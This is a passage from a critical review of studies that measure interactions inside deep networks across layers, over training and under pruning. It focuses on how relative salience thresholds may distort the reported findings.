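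However, they also divide each layer's effects by that layer's output change, which adds a second reference value that varies between layers. Suppose the seven effects at the start of the example belong to an inner layer, and the final layer differs only in that the strongest effect has doubled. The output change rises from 18.7 to 28.7, so after the division every unchanged effect looks 35 percent weaker. Between 16 and 24 percent of the inner layer's strength would then count as forgotten, depending on whether an interaction that falls below the final layer's threshold counts as forgotten entirely or only by the amount it shrank.

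The study finds that high-order interactions are usually weaker than low-order ones, so they drop out first when a threshold rises. A layer that only strengthened a few low-order effects could raise the threshold and so appear to discard high-order interactions. The same problem affects the finding that different networks share more low-order than high-order interactions, as it did in Li and Zhang's comparison of networks.

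The researchers varied one setting, the limit on noise removal, but not the salience threshold. The interactions of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 were almost the same at limits of 3, 4 and 5 percent of the output change.

### Training

In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) followed image, text and point-cloud networks through 512 epochs (passes through the training data). For each input they randomly chose ten units, which were patches of an inner feature map for images, tokens for text, and clusters of points for point clouds. At each stage they added up the strengths of the salient interactions of each order.

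Before training, most of the interaction strength was at medium orders. In the first phase of training, medium- and high-order interactions faded and low-order ones grew. In the second phase, interactions of gradually higher order appeared. This phase began around when the gap between test and training loss started to widen, a common sign of overfitting.

Zhang and colleagues give no value for their threshold. The follow-up, *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, uses 3 percent of the output change and says it follows their definition. It also divides the summed strengths by their average over all orders, because outputs grow enormously during training. Both steps keep uniform growth from distorting the comparison. The finding of a second phase therefore looks fairly secure, since high-order effects are counted only if they exceed a threshold that rises during training.

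The evidence for the first phase is weaker. An untrained network's output barely changes with its input, so a threshold tied to the output change starts very low. Zhang and colleagues model the effects in such a network as independent random numbers. If 1,023 AND effects have a standard deviation of 0.01, the average output change is about 0.26, the threshold is 0.008, and about 450 of the effects are salient. Suppose training then adds a few strong low-order effects that raise the output change to 5. The threshold rises to 0.15, and none of the random effects count as salient, even if training has not changed them. Their absolute sizes would still add up to about 8, more than the output change of 5. Real training probably does shrink some of them, but measuring how much would require the same threshold at every epoch.

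The best-known counts lack a control: an untrained network with the same architecture. The measurements before training partly supply one. Before training, interactions are concentrated at medium orders, as they would be if the effects were random, because ten units form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one. Trained networks have a different distribution, which is some evidence that the architecture alone does not produce their few low-order interactions. Counting interactions before and after training at the same threshold would give stronger evidence.

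One of Zhang and colleagues' tests needs no threshold. They averaged all effects of each order over training images and over test images, and measured how similar the two sets of averages were. The similarity fell as the order rose, which supports their view that high-order interactions generalize less well. Some of this decline is expected, because small errors in the scores cause larger errors in high-order effects.

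The follow-up study explains the second phase with a regression. It assumes that at each stage the network's effects w(S) minimize

average squared error + σ² · Σ 2^|S| · w(S)²

where the error is measured against the scores of the finished network, and σ² is a noise level that falls during training. The penalty doubles with each added unit, so high-order effects stay small until the noise is low. The predicted distributions matched the measured ones well. But the researchers took the target interactions from the finished network and chose the σ² that gave the best match at each epoch. The result is a good description of the path with one adjustable number per epoch, which is easier to achieve than a prediction made in advance.

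In *Monitoring Primitive Interactions During the Training of DNNs*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) instead took their units from an inner layer. They collected the layer's features at many points in training and extracted the ten principal components, the directions in which the features vary most. These components are the units at every checkpoint. Keeping only these components changed accuracy by at most 5 percentage points in the networks they tested.

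To show that few interactions are enough to approximate the network's output, they measured how many of the strongest ones are needed to come within 10 percent of it. The table converts some of their percentages into counts.

| Network | Data | Share of 2,048 interactions | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Film reviews | 0.3% | 6 |
| ResNet-20 | MNIST digits | 0.5% | 10 |
| VGG-11 | MNIST digits | 3.0% | 61 |
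| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 6.3% | 129 |
| Five-layer network | Television news | 3.8% | 78 |
| Eight-layer network | Television news | 30.9% | 633 |

This rule doesn't depend on the strongest effect, and it gives a much wider range of counts than a few dozen. Two networks trained on the same television data differ by a factor of eight. These counts may be too low, because a partial sum can match the output by chance. For example, effects of 10, −6, 4 and 2 add up to 10, so the first interaction alone matches the total.

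Ren and colleagues also sort interactions by how they change during training. "Reliable" ones are stable throughout, "withdrawn" ones appear early and then vanish, "forgotten" ones start strong and fade, "betraying" ones switch from supporting a category to opposing it, and "fluctuating" ones keep changing. Neither a threshold nor division by a positive number can change the sign of an effect, so neither affects the switch in direction that defines betraying interactions. The withdrawn and forgotten groups could be distorted if strength were measured relative to each checkpoint's maximum, as it is in the study's sparsity plots.

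Those plots show sharper curves for principal components than for ordinary input units. The reference may matter here too, because principal component analysis puts as much variation as possible into the first component, which could produce one dominant effect that makes the others look small. For the digits and photographs, the plots also compare ten components with twelve patches.

### Pruning

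Pruning means deleting parameters to make a network smaller. In *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pruned two image classifiers step by step without retraining them. They used ten patches of an inner feature map as units and divided the interactions into low-order (one to three units) and high-order (four or more).

Accuracy stayed around 92 percent until Li and colleagues had deleted 14.6 percent of the parameters of ResNet-56 and 59.8 percent of those of VGG-19. At that point, the networks kept about 82 percent of their low-order interactions, weighted by strength, but only 30 percent of the high-order ones. With further pruning, accuracy fell to about 10 percent, the level of random guessing, and the share of low-order interactions they kept also fell to about 10 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that networks lose accuracy when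 pruning removes low-order interactions.

An interaction counts as preserved if it appears with the same sign on the lists for both the original and the pruned network. The paper gives no strength threshold for these lists. Its main text mentions 50 to 150 interactions per input, while an appendix reports at most 5,000 for 100 inputs, an average of at most 50 per input. The cutoff matters because preservation is all or nothing. With a threshold of 0.5, an effect that falls from 3 to 0.6 counts as fully preserved, while one that falls from 0.6 to 0.4 counts as fully removed. Weighting interactions by their original strength reduces the influence of weak ones on the result, but it doesn't account for how much a preserved interaction has shrunk.

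Li and colleagues also extract the interactions of the original and pruned networks together, using Chen and colleagues' search, which favors effects common to both networks. This probably raises the proportion of interactions counted as preserved, and the list of interactions for the original network can change with the pruning level.

Even with a fixed list, high-order interactions would tend to disappear first, because they are more sensitive to small irregular changes in the scores. A useful control would be to add random errors, as large as the changes pruning causes, to the original network's scores and recompute the preserved shares. If the high-order share fell as much as it does after pruning, the pattern would be weak evidence of an effect specific to pruning.

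Li and colleagues also removed single blocks or feature dimensions from ten larger models, including four language models. When the test loss rose little, the models kept about 70 percent of their low-order interactions, compared with 40 percent when it rose a lot. The researchers describe the loss of low-order interactions that don't cancel each other as the "direct cause" of the decline in performance. But the effects always add up to the score, so a large drop in the score must involve a change in effects that don't cancel. The interactions show how the drop is divided among sets of units, but this is another description of the drop and can't by itself establish the cause.

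### Threshold checks and replication

The layerwise, two-phase and pruning studies do not repeat their comparisons at other salience thresholds. The researchers have already computed every effect, so they could do this without running the networks again. They could apply one fixed threshold to all states, then a relative one, and check whether the same interactions still seem to appear and disappear.

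Quanshi Zhang co-wrote all five studies in this section, so the follow-up study extends the two-phase result to more networks but does not independently replicate it. A group using its own code, units and baselines would provide a stronger test, especially of the first phase, where the threshold itself may remove many of the interactions.
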